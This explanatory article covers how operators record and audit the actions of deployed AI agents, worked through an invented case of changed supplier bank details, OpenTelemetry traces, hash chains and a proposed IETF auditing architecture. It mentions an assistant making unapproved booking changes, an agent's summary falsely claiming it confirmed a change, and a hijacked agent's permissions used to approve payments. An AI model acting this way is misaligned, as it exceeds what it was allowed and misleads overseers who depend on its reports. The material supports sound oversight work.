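# Observability for deployed AI agents: recording what they do, telling it apart from human work, and noticing when it is odd

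## What it means to observe a deployed AI agent

The observability of an AI agent is how well the people running it can find out what it has done. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a task by choosing and carrying out actions in other systems, such as sending a message or changing a database entry. An agent's operator is the person or firm that deploys it and is accountable for what it does. Agents often act through accounts and programs that people also use, so an operator reviewing a week's work may be unable to tell which parts a person did.

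### An invented example

An invented firm of twelve people supplies plumbing and heating parts to the trade. It runs one agent, which answers routine mail, files documents and enters purchase invoices in the accounting package. The agent performs about 400 actions a day. Nobody set up an account for it, so it works under the office manager's login.

One Tuesday morning the manager opens the accounting package to prepare the weekly payments and sees new bank details for a valve manufacturer, to which the firm owes £18,400. The change is recorded under the manager's name at 16:12 on Monday, but the manager does not remember making it. The entry would look the same however the change came about. The manufacturer may really have moved banks and written to say so, in which case the agent, or the manager in a hurry, did the right thing. A fraudster may have sent the letter. Or someone may have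 stolen the password and made the change without the agent playing any part.

The manager now wants to know what the agent did on Monday afternoon, whether the agent or the manager changed the bank details, and when anyone would have noticed if the manager had paid without looking at that line. Answering the first question requires a record of the agent's actions. Answering the second requires the record to identify the agent and the manager separately, which a shared login prevents. Noticing the change requires a person or a program to check changes, with some idea of what an ordinary change of bank details looks like.

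### Agents, tool calls and shared systems

The difference between ordinary software and an agent is a matter of degree. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*, define agency as the degree to which an AI system acts directly in the world towards long-term goals, with little human intervention or instruction on how to reach them. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) used firmer criteria to decide which products to include in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of 30 widely used agents. Among other things, a system had to be able to make at least three tool calls reliably on its own, choose its tools, and write to a computer as well as read from it. They also caution that words such as "choose" and "pursue" are shorthand for computation and imply no human-like intention.

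The trade supplier's agent counts as an agent on either account. A mail rule that moves every message with "invoice" in the subject line to a folder does not, because it acts but selects nothing. A chatbot that drafts a reply for the manager to copy and send doesn't count either, because the manager is the one who acts. A program that writes the reply and sends it once the manager clicks "approve" is a harder case. Because Chan and colleagues allow for agents that need a user's approval for some actions, it is still an agent, though a less autonomous one. A good record of its work would have to include the manager's click.

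A tool call is one request by an agent to an outside program. An agent's model produces text, and the software around it, which Chan and colleagues call scaffolding, turns some of that text into action. When an invoice arrives, the scaffolding passes the message to the model along with a list of available tools. The model's output names a tool and gives the details of the request, such as which attachment to open. The scaffolding runs the request and returns the result, and the model produces the next request. Entering one invoice might take five calls: read the message, open the attachment, look up the supplier, create the entry, and file the document. Because each call passes from the agent to another program, the software on either side can record it. What happens inside the model between calls is not recorded in the mailbox or the accounts.

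Some agents use a graphical interface instead of one made for programs. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) describes OpenAI's first agent, released in January 2025, as typing, clicking and scrolling in a browser much as human users do. The website then receives clicks and keystrokes with no label showing whether a person or an agent made them.

A shared system is one that both people and agents act in. The trade supplier has at least three: the mailbox, the document folders and the accounting package. Agents also act in shared systems that belong to other organisations. In August 2026 Australia's cyber-security authority, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), drew attention to an ABC News report about an AI assistant that a user had asked to book gym classes. The assistant made unapproved changes in the booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. It also removed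 another customer from a waiting list and could not undo this. That customer had no part in the request and would have had little reason to suspect an agent.

### Observability, logging, monitoring and explainability

Observability is an established term in software engineering. OpenTelemetry's *Observability primer*, the introductory guide of an open-source project for recording what software does, describes it as understanding a system from the outside, by asking questions about it without knowing its inner workings, including questions nobody foresaw. By the primer's test, developers have recorded enough when they can investigate a problem without first adding more recording. Nobody at the trade supplier planned to ask which message the agent had read just before 16:12 on a Monday. The agent is observable in that respect if the manager can find out on Tuesday from existing records, without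 having to switch on extra recording and wait for the same thing to happen again.

Logging means keeping logs, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines as records of the events occurring within an organisation's systems and networks. An audit log (a system's own list of who did what to it and when) is one form, and a trace, which links all the steps of one agent run, is a richer one. NIST defines monitoring as continual checking or observing "in order to identify change from the performance level required or expected", so somebody has to decide what to expect before monitoring can begin. Explainability concerns the model itself. Chan and colleagues separate it from visibility, describing it as whether one can understand why an AI system generated a particular output.

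The trade supplier could have logging and little else. The accounting package would record every change, but no one would read the list. The list would also be of limited use on Tuesday because, according to OpenTelemetry, log messages usually lack context such as where a request came from. Nothing would link the 16:12 entry to the letter that prompted it.

Monitoring without logging is less familiar. Chan and colleagues compare it to a messaging app in which a filter deletes harmful messages at once, whether or not the company keeps the chats. The firm could similarly have a rule that texts the manager whenever a supplier's bank details change, but stores nothing. The manager would have heard about the valve manufacturer on Monday afternoon. But when the accountant asked in March about a change made in November, the only record would be an old text message.

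Suppose instead that the agent's maker supplied a tool that explains the model by showing which phrases in a letter make it more likely to update a supplier's details. The manager could learn a lot about the model and still not know whether the agent had made Monday's change. Giving the agent the same letter again would not settle this either, because agents may act differently on prompts that appear identical, as six security agencies from five countries warn in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026).

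Observability without explainability is probably the most useful of these partial states. A linked record might show that a message arrived at 16:09, and that the agent opened its attachment at 16:11 and called the accounting package at 16:12. The manager would then know what happened and who did it. They would not know why the model treated the letter as genuine, but the firm can hold a payment without knowing that. The same record would not have helped on Monday afternoon if nobody was watching. Observability does depend on logging for questions about the past, since a firm that keeps no records can observe its agent only while it runs.

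### Identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs

Much of the current discussion goes back to the paper by Chan and colleagues, which appeared in January 2024, when agents still struggled with some simple tasks. They wrote for regulators as much as for operators. By visibility they mean information about who uses AI agents, and where, why and how. This is broader than observability. A government, for example, may want to know how many firms let agents pay invoices, which it cannot learn from any single firm's records. They assess three measures (agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs) and present them as options for further study, without calling for immediate adoption.

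An agent identifier indicates whether an AI agent took part in an interaction and, in stricter versions, which agent it was. It could be a watermark on an image or a line in the request header of a tool call. It could also point to an "agent card" listing details such as the agent's user, its developer, the tools it can reach and its safety test results. An identifier on the 16:12 request would have distinguished the agent from the manager, provided that the accounting package stored it. Such identifiers are far from standard. Staufer and colleagues studied 30 agents and, for 21 of them, found no documented practice of disclosing by default that an AI was acting. They relied on public documents and correspondence with developers up to the end of 2025 and did not test the products, so some agents may disclose more than their documentation suggests.

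Real-time monitoring analyses an agent's activity as it happens, so that someone can intervene. Chan and colleagues expect programs to do most of it because agents take many actions quickly. They think it works best for breaches of clear rules, such as a forbidden action, an exceeded cap or a leak of sensitive information. The monitor can also pause an action, such as a change of bank details, until the user confirms it, much as banks suspend an account when they suspect fraud. Other errors look harmless one at a time. If the agent booked a small delivery charge to the wrong cost code every day, no single entry would break a rule, and the mistake might surface only in the quarter's totals.

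Activity logs record some of an agent's inputs and outputs, so that investigators can later work out what happened and who was responsible. They can hold occasional summaries or every step. Some harms appear only after an agent has stopped running, so Chan and colleagues conclude that logs may have to be kept for a significant time afterward. Logging conflicts with privacy, however. Chan and colleagues observe that when an agent stands in for a person, information about the agent may amount to information about its user. For example, a full log of what the trade supplier's agent reads would duplicate the office manager's correspondence.

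Observation also depends on who holds the information. Chan and colleagues use *deployer* for the company that runs an agent and serves it to users. The trade supplier rents its agent from a vendor, so the vendor is the deployer. The supplier is the operator, but Chan and colleagues would call it a user. By default, the vendor can see every input and output. The maker of the accounting package sees the requests that reach it, and the mail provider sees the mail. The supplier sees what these companies show it. The vendor may also have agreed to keep very little. When the paper appeared, some cloud providers were already offering business customers "no-logging" terms for language models, and Google's version kept logs for 72 hours.

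### Why fuller records have not brought full visibility

Kolt, a legal scholar and co-author of the 2024 paper, approaches the subject through the law and economics of agency, the study of what can go wrong when one party (the agent) acts for another (the principal). A recurring difficulty is that the agent knows things the principal does not. This difficulty is easier to address with AI agents than with employees, because developers can design AI agents to record their activities automatically and in detail. The software around an agent can log every letter it reads and every figure it checks, which an office manager does not do. Developers can also read the intermediate reasoning that a model writes out before it acts, and researchers can run experiments on agents that they could not run on people.

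Kolt nevertheless considers visibility limited, partly because agents act too quickly and on too large a scale for the usual ways of supervising people. Four hundred actions a day is modest by the standards Kolt has in mind, but a manager who spent thirty seconds checking each would need three hours and twenty minutes, time the firm presumably bought the agent to save. Researchers also only partly understand how language models produce their outputs, and when Kolt wrote, attempts to reverse-engineer them concentrated on models much smaller than commercial ones. The agent's written reasoning may not reflect how it actually operates. This second problem mainly affects explainability, and a firm can still record that its agent changed a bank account at 16:12.

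Kolt's remaining reason is that people outside the leading AI companies have little information about how those companies design and test their systems. The later index supports this, as it found no published internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents. It also shows roughly how far products fall short of the records that Kolt says agents could keep. Staufer and colleagues found detailed action traces with visible reasoning in ten agents, and summarised reasoning without detailed tool traces in six. Twelve provided no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reached a usage limit. For many of the agents sold to businesses, public documents did not make clear whether a customer could monitor an individual run. Kolt is also a senior author of the index, so these works are not independent, but the counts rest on public sources that the team archived.

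More recording can also make an agent's work harder to follow. Guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and other agencies warns that agents' logs grow very large and are often repetitive and loosely structured, and that the tools an agent uses may act outside the boundary its operator monitors. One scenario in the guidance is similar to what happened at the trade supplier on Tuesday. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent's permissions to modify contracts and approve payments. Detection is delayed because no alert goes off and the audit logs look legitimate, since the actions ran under a trusted identity. The scenario is hypothetical, and the guidance gives no figures for how often anything like it occurs.

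Good records and an attentive reader are not enough, because monitoring, as Kolt puts it, identifies problems without preventing them. After the text message at 16:12, the trade supplier keeps its £18,400 only if somebody phones the valve manufacturer, on a number the firm already had, before Tuesday's payments go out.

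## Where the record of an agent's actions is kept

On Tuesday morning the office manager could look for a record of Monday's change of bank details in three places. The agent's own software may have kept a trace. The accounting package, like the mailbox and the document folders, may have an audit log. The programs between the agent and those systems, which check its login or pass on its requests, may also have logs. Different companies control these records, and each record covers a different part of what the agent did that afternoon.

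### What each place contains

A trace can show what set off an agent's run, how often the software called the model, and which tools it used in what order, including steps that changed nothing, such as looking up a supplier. A trace exists only if developers have instrumented the agent, meaning that its code emits a record as it runs. According to OpenTelemetry's *AI Agent Observability*, some frameworks for building agents have this built in, while others depend on separate libraries. A trace covers only the agent's side of events, so it can show the request the agent sent to the accounting package and the reply it received, but not what the manager typed into the same package a minute later.

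Whoever runs the agent's software controls its trace. For the trade supplier, that is the vendor. According to OpenAI's *Tracing*, traces are on by default, and customers can view them in an OpenAI dashboard or, if their organisation has enabled export, download them through OpenAI's programming interface. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, supplies a kit for building agents in which recording is off until the developer switches it on and names a destination. If that destination stops responding, the agent by default carries on and discards the records without an error message, so a missing span does not prove that the agent did nothing. According to Anthropic's *Configure a custom OpenTelemetry collector for Office agents*, only Enterprise customers and firms that reach the models through a cloud provider or a gateway can export traces from its agents in office software.

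An audit log covers only one system but records everyone who uses it, including a thief with a stolen password. The accounting package's log identifies users only by login and contains nothing about what they did in other systems. The package's maker decides which fields the log has and how much of it customers can see.

Several kinds of program can operate between the agent and the accounting package. One is an identity provider, a service that checks logins for other programs. Its log can show when somebody connected the agent to the manager's account and when each later session began, but not what happened during a session. The firm's administrator can usually read this log, although another company runs the service.

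A tool gateway receives an agent's tool calls and forwards them. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (Mishra and Sharad, 2026) proposes a gateway that records who authorised each call, which agent made it, what it acted on, and whether it was a read, write, share or invoke action. The gateway keeps no message content, and it writes "unknown" rather than leaving a blank when the authorisation is missing. Whoever owns the gateway, whether operator or vendor, controls the record. Wang (2026), writing for TrueFoundry, a company that sells gateways, points out in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that a gateway cannot record work that never passes through it, including the agent's planning and any tools that run inside the application. Mishra and Sharad acknowledge that calls which bypass their gateway leave no direct sign, and that an investigator can at most notice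 that expected activity is missing.

A network proxy, which forwards a firm's internet traffic, is often the least informative of these. Most traffic is encrypted, and a proxy that does not decrypt it records only which server a computer contacted, when, and how much data passed. At the trade supplier, the proxy would have no record of Monday's change, because the agent runs on the vendor's machines and its requests to the accounting package never cross the supplier's network.

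### Traces and spans in the OpenTelemetry conventions

A trace consists of spans, each recording one step. All the spans in a trace share a trace ID. Each span also has its own ID, a start and end time, the ID of its parent (the step it belongs to), and a set of named values called attributes. OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI specify names for these spans and attributes, so that the same software can read traces from different agents.

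The outermost span of an agent run is usually named `invoke_agent`, followed by the agent's name. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* requires it to record the type of operation and the model's provider. When available, the agent's name, ID and version should also be included, along with a conversation ID that links several runs in one exchange. If the run failed, an attribute records the type of error. The list has no attribute for the person the agent acted for, so developers have to add that themselves. Anthropic warns that the identity its kit attaches by default belongs to the credential the software uses. In a service with many users, that identity is the same for all of them.

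Each call to the model has its own span, typically named `chat` followed by the model's name. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommends recording both the model requested and the model that responded, since a provider may serve a more specific version than the customer requested. It also recommends recording the number of input and output tokens (the word fragments that models process) and the reason the model stopped.

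When the software around the model runs a tool call, it records an `execute_tool` span. The span's attributes include the tool's name and, if there is one, a tool-call ID. In traces from OpenAI's and Anthropic's products, model calls and tool calls are both children of the agent's span, so a tool call is not the child of the model call that requested it. The tool-call ID links the two, because it also appears in the model's output.

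By default, however, the conventions leave out the model's output, its instructions, the messages it receives, and the arguments and results of each tool call. With these settings, a trace shows that the agent called a tool named `update_supplier` at 16:12, and that the call took two seconds and produced no error. The supplier's identity and new details would be in the arguments, which an operator must opt to record.

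### The status of the conventions

Secondary sources disagree about whether these conventions are finished. Business Tech Navigator, for example, describes them as a release that provides concrete attributes and trace structures. OpenTelemetry's own pages gave their status as "Development", both for the documents as a whole and for the spans described above, although a few general attributes such as the error type were already stable. OpenTelemetry has since replaced the old text with a notice, *Moved*, that directs readers to a separate repository for generative AI. Wang checked that repository on 21 August 2026 and found it still marked Development, with no official release. The move may have caused some of the confusion. It was part of a numbered release of OpenTelemetry's general conventions in June 2026, which marked the old definitions as deprecated because they had moved.

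The label has practical consequences. The database vendor Greptime (2026) lists changes to the generative AI conventions in every release from 1.37 to 1.41. One of them replaced the attribute `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, so a saved search that uses only the old name would miss records from upgraded software. Creating the records also takes substantial engineering time for each new framework, according to OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026), which describes a trial in which AI agents did much of the work while engineers reviewed the results.

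Companies are adopting the format anyway. OpenAI's exported traces use OpenTelemetry's file format. Smith (2026) reported in *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* that Anthropic added trace export to its developer platform as a public beta in October 2026. Operators can therefore expect to move traces between tools today, but should note which version of the conventions each agent follows.

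### The changed bank details as a trace

Suppose the trade supplier's vendor does keep traces, with message content turned off. The vendor has also added one attribute that is not in the conventions, the mailbox's ID for the message that started the run. A message supposedly from the valve manufacturer arrives at 16:09. The agent's software picks it up at 16:11:20, and the run produces eight spans.

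| Span | Name | Parent | Start | Duration | Selected attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | `invoke_agent office-assistant` | none | 16:11:20 | 58 s | message ID M-5508 |
| B | `chat` | A | 16:11:20 | 6 s | stopped to call a tool |
| C | `execute_tool open_attachment` | A | 16:11:26 | 2 s | tool-call ID call-71 |
| D | `chat` | A | 16:11:28 | 14 s | stopped to call a tool |
| E | `execute_tool find_supplier` | A | 16:11:42 | 1 s | tool-call ID call-72 |
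| F | `chat` | A | 16:11:43 | 21 s | stopped to call a tool |
| G | `execute_tool update_supplier` | A | 16:12:04 | 2 s | tool-call ID call-73 |
| H | `chat` | A | 16:12:06 | 12 s | finished |

The accounting package's audit log has one line for the same moment. It shows that the bank details for supplier 2217 were changed on Monday at 16:12:05, and it lists the office manager as the user and call-73 as the request ID. The manager knows from the supplier list that 2217 is the valve manufacturer.

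The manager can now work backwards from the request ID in the log. It matches the tool-call ID on span G, so the agent's call made the change. G's parent, A, carries the message ID M-5508, and searching the mailbox for that ID finds the letter. The timestamps support the match, since 16:12:05 falls within the two seconds that G lasted. They matter less than the ID because clocks on different computers can disagree. If the accounting package's clock were a minute fast, its entry would appear to come after the run ended, but the ID would still connect the two records.

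This requires two companies to cooperate, because the vendor's software has to send the ID with the request and the accounting package has to store it. Software developers already have a standard for passing such information, W3C Trace Context. One program sends the next its trace ID and current span ID, so the receiving program can record its own work as part of the same trace. Honeycomb, which sells observability software, advises putting the conversation ID on every span that results from an agent's action, including spans in other systems. Without that ID, developers see only the model's side of a run, and Honeycomb says the cause of a problem is often elsewhere.

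### The same records without the identifier

If the log line lacked "request ID call-73" and the manager was also working in the accounting package, the trace might not show which change the agent made. The log might, for example, contain another line a second later: "16:12:06; user, office manager; supplier 2240; telephone number changed". The trace shows that the agent updated one supplier between 16:12:04 and 16:12:06, which fits both lines. The agent may have changed the bank details while the manager corrected a telephone number, or the other way round.

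The manager can still be certain that an agent run took place, that it began with the letter, and that it successfully updated some supplier's record. The letter makes it likely that the agent changed the bank details, but the manager can no longer establish this from the records, and so cannot rule out that a person using the manager's login made the change. If the trace had included the tool call's arguments, the number 2217 in span G would have settled the question. Message content can therefore substitute for a missing identifier if the details are distinctive enough.

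Mishra and Sharad prove a general version of this. They consider an agent that works under several grants of authority from users, such as "summarise our sales" and "answer this customer", and an investigator who wants to assign each recorded event to the grant that covered it. If neither the attributes of the events nor the parent links between them depend on the true assignment, then at least two different assignments produce exactly the same records, and the investigator cannot tell from those records which one is true.

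One of their examples has five events within a short period, all by the same user and agent: the agent reads a document, searches a chat channel, reads another document, posts a draft summary to the channel and writes a report. Each event has its own trace ID. Grouping them by time gives one task, grouping by tool gives two, and grouping by trace gives five. (An earlier example in the paper, with six events, does not work as printed, because the two groupings it contrasts select the same three events. The proof does not rely on it.)

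The result is nearly true by definition, since records that omit a fact cannot be guaranteed to reveal it. How much it matters in practice depends on how often tasks overlap. Mishra and Sharad assumed in their simulations that 10% to 40% of users had two or more grants running at once, a range they chose to strain the methods they were comparing. An agent that handles one message at a time, with nobody else on its login, would leave few ambiguous entries even without identifiers. The trade supplier's difficulty comes from the shared login.

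They also show why a trace ID may be the wrong identifier. If the manager had told the agent on Friday to keep all supplier details up to date, Monday's run would be a new trace, with no parent link to Friday's instruction. An ID for the instruction, attached to every action under it, would link Monday's actions to it. Mishra and Sharad want the gateway to issue these IDs to users who have logged in, because otherwise a faulty or compromised agent could label its actions with someone else's instruction.

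### The agent's summary of its own work

Many agents finish by reporting what they have done. At the end of Monday, the trade supplier's agent might send the manager the message "Updated bank details for one supplier after confirming the change with them." The model generated that sentence the same way it generates replies to customers, whereas a tool span exists because the software around the model ran something. If the vendor records message content, the summary will also appear in a trace, but that shows only that the agent made the statement.

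The manager can check the statement against the spans. Between opening the attachment and updating the supplier, the agent made one tool call, a lookup in the firm's own accounting package. The trace contains no email to the manufacturer and no other step that could have confirmed anything. Unless the agent has a tool that the instrumentation doesn't cover, the summary is wrong.

Checking every sentence of every summary against the record by hand would be tedious. *LEDGER* (2026) describes a system that arranges records from existing tracing tools around an agent's claims, so that a reviewer can go from a reported result to the actions and checks behind it. The system assists human reviewers, and it can find only evidence that the tracing tools captured.

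Spans have limits as evidence too. The absence of an error on span G means only that the accounting package accepted the request, and it would also have accepted a fraudster's account number. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) makes the same point about web services, where a success code is often taken as a sign of health. It adds that an agent's mistakes may surface long after their cause. In its example, an agent retrieves an out-of-date memory record at step 3, which leads to a failure at step 18. OpenTelemetry's spans do not capture how fresh such a record was.

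They also do not capture why the model acted as it did. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) argues that investigators cannot in general reconstruct an agent's reasoning afterwards from the saved state of the software, and proposes recording the reasoning separately as the agent works. If that record consists of the model's own explanations, it is open to the same doubt as the summary.

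### A log entry without its content

Some audit logs record that a request was made but not what it contained. The log line above, for example, shows that bank details changed but not the old or new account number. The manager can read the current number on the supplier's page, but if somebody changed it again at 17:40, the number entered at 16:12 is gone, and the log shows only that there were two changes.

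A trace with default settings does not help, because it omits the arguments. The firm would then have two records that agree on the time and the action but lack the account number. The letter in the mailbox contains the number the sender asked for, but if the agent misread a digit, only the arguments of the tool call or a fuller audit log would reveal the error. To restore the previous details, the manager would need a source outside both records, such as the bank's list of past payments.

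### Agents that start other agents

An agent can pass part of its task to another agent, often called a subagent. OpenAI gives figures from a recorded session in which a main agent started two subagents. One ran a command and the other fetched two documents. The trace lasted 97 seconds and contained 3 agent spans, 11 model responses and 10 tool calls. The main agent's span was the parent of both subagents' spans, and each subagent's steps appeared under its own span. A reader could therefore follow any tool call back to the agent that made it, and from there to the request that started the session.

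That works when one company's software runs all the agents and passes the parent's ID along. Anthropic's kit does the same for the subagents it starts. But LangChain, which makes tools for building and tracing agents, cautions that its connection to Anthropic's hosted agents traces only the top level of a session. Subagents' events arrive in a separate stream that the connection doesn't yet support, so a subagent may be visible in one tool and missing from another.

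*Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes a system for monitoring IT operations in which five of the agents each write their own log. Following a request across them requires joining the logs of every agent it reached. The paper notes that if the agents passed the trace's identifying information to one another, the request could be followed directly.

Ordinary programs that an agent starts raise a similar problem. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can pass its current trace and span IDs to the commands it runs, so that their spans fit into the same trace. According to Anthropic's documentation, it does not pass on the settings that specify where to send those spans. A program started this way could therefore have the correct parent ID but send no records, unless a developer had configured it separately.

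In the trade supplier example, suppose the agent had handed the letter to a subagent that specialises in supplier records. If the vendor traced only the top level, the manager would see that the main agent delegated something at 16:11 and received an answer a minute later. The change to the bank details would appear in the accounting package's log but not in any trace.

### The cost of recording content

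Recording everything would close several of these gaps, but OpenTelemetry advises operators not to do so by default because the content is often large and sensitive, regulations may restrict its storage, and different people may need access to operational data and to user data.

The record grows quickly because each call to the model normally includes the conversation so far. In the bank-details run, the text of the attachment would appear four times, once as the result of span C and once in the input to each of the three later model calls. The agents in OpenAI's example processed 252,468 tokens between them, more than 98% of which were input. At roughly four characters per token, that is about a megabyte of text for a minute and a half of work.

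Even so, a small firm is unlikely to have trouble with storage. The trade supplier's 400 actions a day amount to about 80 runs of five tool calls. If every run were as large as OpenAI's example, recording them all in full would take about 80 megabytes a day, or 20 gigabytes over 250 working days, not counting images. A company with thousands of agents would pay much more for storage. *Towards an Agent Operating System* describes the choice of how much to record as unresolved, because a single model call is too small a unit to explain what an agent did and a full record of every run is expensive.

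Privacy is the more serious concern for a firm of twelve people. The office mailbox receives customers' complaints and home addresses, suppliers' account numbers, and perhaps an employee's sick note. If content capture is on, an agent that reads this mail copies it into the trace, where the vendor's engineers or a separate observability company may be able to read it. Deleting the original message does not delete the copy. Anthropic tells developers to leave the content settings off unless they have approval to store such data in the system that receives it. OpenAI's traces, however, are on by default and display the inputs and outputs recorded for each step.

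OpenTelemetry describes two ways for operators to record content if they need it. They can put it directly on the spans, which the project considers best suited to cases such as testing, where volumes are manageable and privacy rules either do not apply or are met. They can also store it elsewhere and put only a reference on the span, so that fewer people have access to the content than to the trace. The project recommends separate storage for live systems with large volumes or sensitive data, but it has not yet documented a common way to write the references.

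Recording can also be selective. Wang advises that, before recording content, companies decide what to filter, how long to keep it and who may retrieve it. The trade supplier could ask its vendor to record arguments only for tools that change suppliers or payments, and to cut account numbers to their last four digits. Span G would then have contained "supplier 2217" and the last four digits of the new account, enough to tell the agent's change from the manager's. The trace would have held none of the day's correspondence.

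## Whether the record can be relied on

If the vendor recorded the arguments of tool calls, its trace would show the office manager that the agent made Monday's change. But if the manager then asked the vendor to refund a payment that had gone to a fraudster, the vendor might produce a trace showing that the manager had clicked "approve" at 16:11. The manager could not check whether the trace had been altered since Monday.

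### Completeness, integrity, independence and retention

A record is complete if every action is in it. It has integrity if nobody has altered it since the software wrote it, and independence if the party whose actions it describes does not control it. Its retention is adequate if the keeper does not delete it before somebody needs it. Each of these properties can fail while the other three hold, though people often don't distinguish them when they call a log reliable.

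A log is incomplete if, for example, the accounting package records changes that users make on its screens but not changes uploaded in a spreadsheet. If the agent uploads new details for forty suppliers, none of those changes will appear in the log, even if its entries are all correct, it goes back seven years, and it is held by the package's maker, where neither the firm nor the agent's vendor can edit it.

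An honest mistake can damage a log's integrity. Suppose the package's maker moves its customers' logs to a new database, and a faulty conversion turns 16:12 into 15:12. No entry is lost, the maker has no stake in what the agent did, and the log remains available. But the change of bank details now appears to come an hour before the agent's run began, so the agent seems not to have made it.

The vendor's trace could be complete, unaltered and several years old and still not be independent, because the vendor stores it, the vendor's engineers can edit it, and the vendor may have to pay if the agent was at fault. An insurer would have only the vendor's word that the trace was accurate. A firm can also create this problem by accident. The trade supplier's agent works under the office manager's login, so if the manager's account can clear the accounting package's log, the agent can clear it too.

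Retention fails when a good record expires too soon. With the 72-hour limit that Google once applied under its "no-logging" terms, the record of Monday's change would be deleted by 16:12 on Thursday.

An entry can be missing from a record for three reasons. The software may never have written it, in which case the record was incomplete from the start. Somebody may have removed it afterwards, in which case the record has lost its integrity. Or the keeper may have deleted it on schedule with everything else from that month, in which case the retention period was too short. The usual technique for exposing alterations can help only in the second case.

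### A hash chain of three entries

Making a record tamper-evident means that alterations leave signs a later reader can detect, though people can still make them. One common method is a hash chain. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short digest, and the same text always gives the same digest. In a hash chain, the software calculates each entry's digest from the entry and the previous entry's digest.

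Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, whose digests are usually written as 64 characters. A toy function is easier to follow. Multiply the previous digest by 3, add the time as a four-digit number, add the supplier number, and keep the last three digits of the result. The first entry has no predecessor, so its previous digest counts as 0. Three entries from Monday afternoon would then look like this:

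| Entry | Content | Calculation | Digest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16:05, supplier 2198, telephone number changed | 0 + 1605 + 2198 = 3803 | 803 |
| 2 | 16:12, supplier 2217, bank details changed | (3 × 803) + 1612 + 2217 = 6238 | 238 |
| 3 | 16:40, supplier 2240, address changed | (3 × 238) + 1640 + 2240 = 4594 | 594 |

That evening an intruder edits entry 2 to read "supplier 2271", hoping to hide the change to the valve manufacturer. Anyone who recalculates entry 2 now gets 6292, which gives a digest of 292, but the log still has 238. The intruder can change 238 to 292, but then entry 3 fails the check, because its digest should be 756 and the log has 594. To hide the edit, the intruder has to recalculate every later digest as well.

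The toy function is far too weak for real use. Changing 2217 to 3217 would give 7238, but the digest would still be 238, so comparing digests would not detect the edit. No published method can find two texts with the same SHA-256 digest.

Even with a strong hash function, a hash chain cannot show that an event was never logged. If the package had not logged the change at 16:12, the entry for 16:40 would have directly followed the one for 16:05. Its digest would have been 289, and the whole chain would have passed verification. Numbering the entries would not help, since the software assigns a number only when it writes an entry. The chain also cannot show that somebody has deleted its last entries, because without entry 3 the first two still form a valid chain.

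The chain also cannot reveal that somebody has replaced all of it. An intruder who can rewrite the whole log can produce one with the digests 803, 292 and 756, which contains no error. Doing so is no real obstacle, because a computer can recalculate the digests for thousands of entries almost instantly.

### Outside copies and receipts

An outside copy makes replacement detectable. Suppose the accounting package emails its latest digest to the firm's external accountant at 17:00 every day. On Monday the accountant receives 594. On Tuesday the altered log ends in 756, so the accountant knows somebody has changed it, but not where. A copy of the full log would also show which entry changed and what it used to be, but the accountant would then hold the firm's supplier data.

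The email protects only what was in the log at 17:00. If the intruder had edited entry 2 and recalculated the chain at 16:50, the accountant would have received the digest of a false log. Sending digests more often leaves less time for such an edit, but it doesn't help with events that the package never logged.

An insurer might suspect the accountant of siding with a client. To deal with this, a separate service can enter the digest in its own log and return a receipt, which is a signed statement that it has done so. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) calls this service a transparency log. Nobody can remove or reorder its entries, and everyone with access sees the same history, so the vendor couldn't show one version of Monday's trace to the trade supplier and another to the insurer. A receipt proves that a record existed with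 certain content when the service registered it, but not that the content was true. The service itself may also be compromised. Where that is a concern, the paper proposes that companies register records with several services and compare them.

### The proposed IETF auditing architecture

Receipts are part of a larger design that Mirja Kühlewind of Ericsson and Henk Birkholz of the German research institute Fraunhofer SIT submitted in May 2026 to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. They argue that traditional logs typically record an event such as "payment executed" without linking it to what the user asked for or who approved it. In one example, a user asks an agent to book a cheap flight. That agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a non-cancellable business-class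 ticket. Without linked records, the user cannot tell which of the three agents was at fault or whom to ask for a refund.

The architecture has no central observer. The user's software, the agent and each outside service record their own part, and every request carries identifiers that connect the records. W3C Trace Context could serve as a basis for these, but Kühlewind and Birkholz would extend it to cover identity, delegation and permissions. The auditing layer adds four things to existing systems:

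- **Audit records** describe actions and authority. The accounting package would write one for Monday's change, based on the request it received and not on the agent's report of it. Others would show what the agent had permission to do, who gave that permission, and any later change to it, so that an auditor could work out what the agent was allowed to do at 16:12.
- **Interaction records** contain prompts, the model's responses, approvals and refusals. If the manager had told the agent on Friday to keep all supplier details up to date, that instruction would be in one, and the audit record of Monday's change could point back to it.
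- **Attestation references** lead to evidence about the computer environment that produced a record, such as which software was running and how it was configured. With such evidence the vendor could show that Monday's trace came from the normal version of its agent. At the weakest level, the producer of a record merely signs it.
- **Transparency receipts** show that a record existed at a certain time.

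This design focuses most on integrity and independence. According to Kühlewind and Birkholz, an agent that records itself can produce useful data but cannot on its own give a third party proof that nobody can later deny. They therefore separate the store of records from the agent. Their September revision adds an alternative in which each agent runs its own store and sends its records to the store of the agent it is dealing with. They acknowledge that this places more trust in whoever operates the agent. It would probably still help in a dispute between the companies operating the two agents, since neither could alter the other's copy.

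The record is more complete because two parties record the same action. If the vendor's trace omits a tool call, the accounting package's record should still include it. This fails if the package's maker refuses to record what happened, or if all the parties collude. Kühlewind and Birkholz list both cases as unsolved, and they leave record retention to later guidance. The architecture is meant for establishing what happened after the fact. It does not cover real-time enforcement, so it would not have delayed Tuesday's payment.

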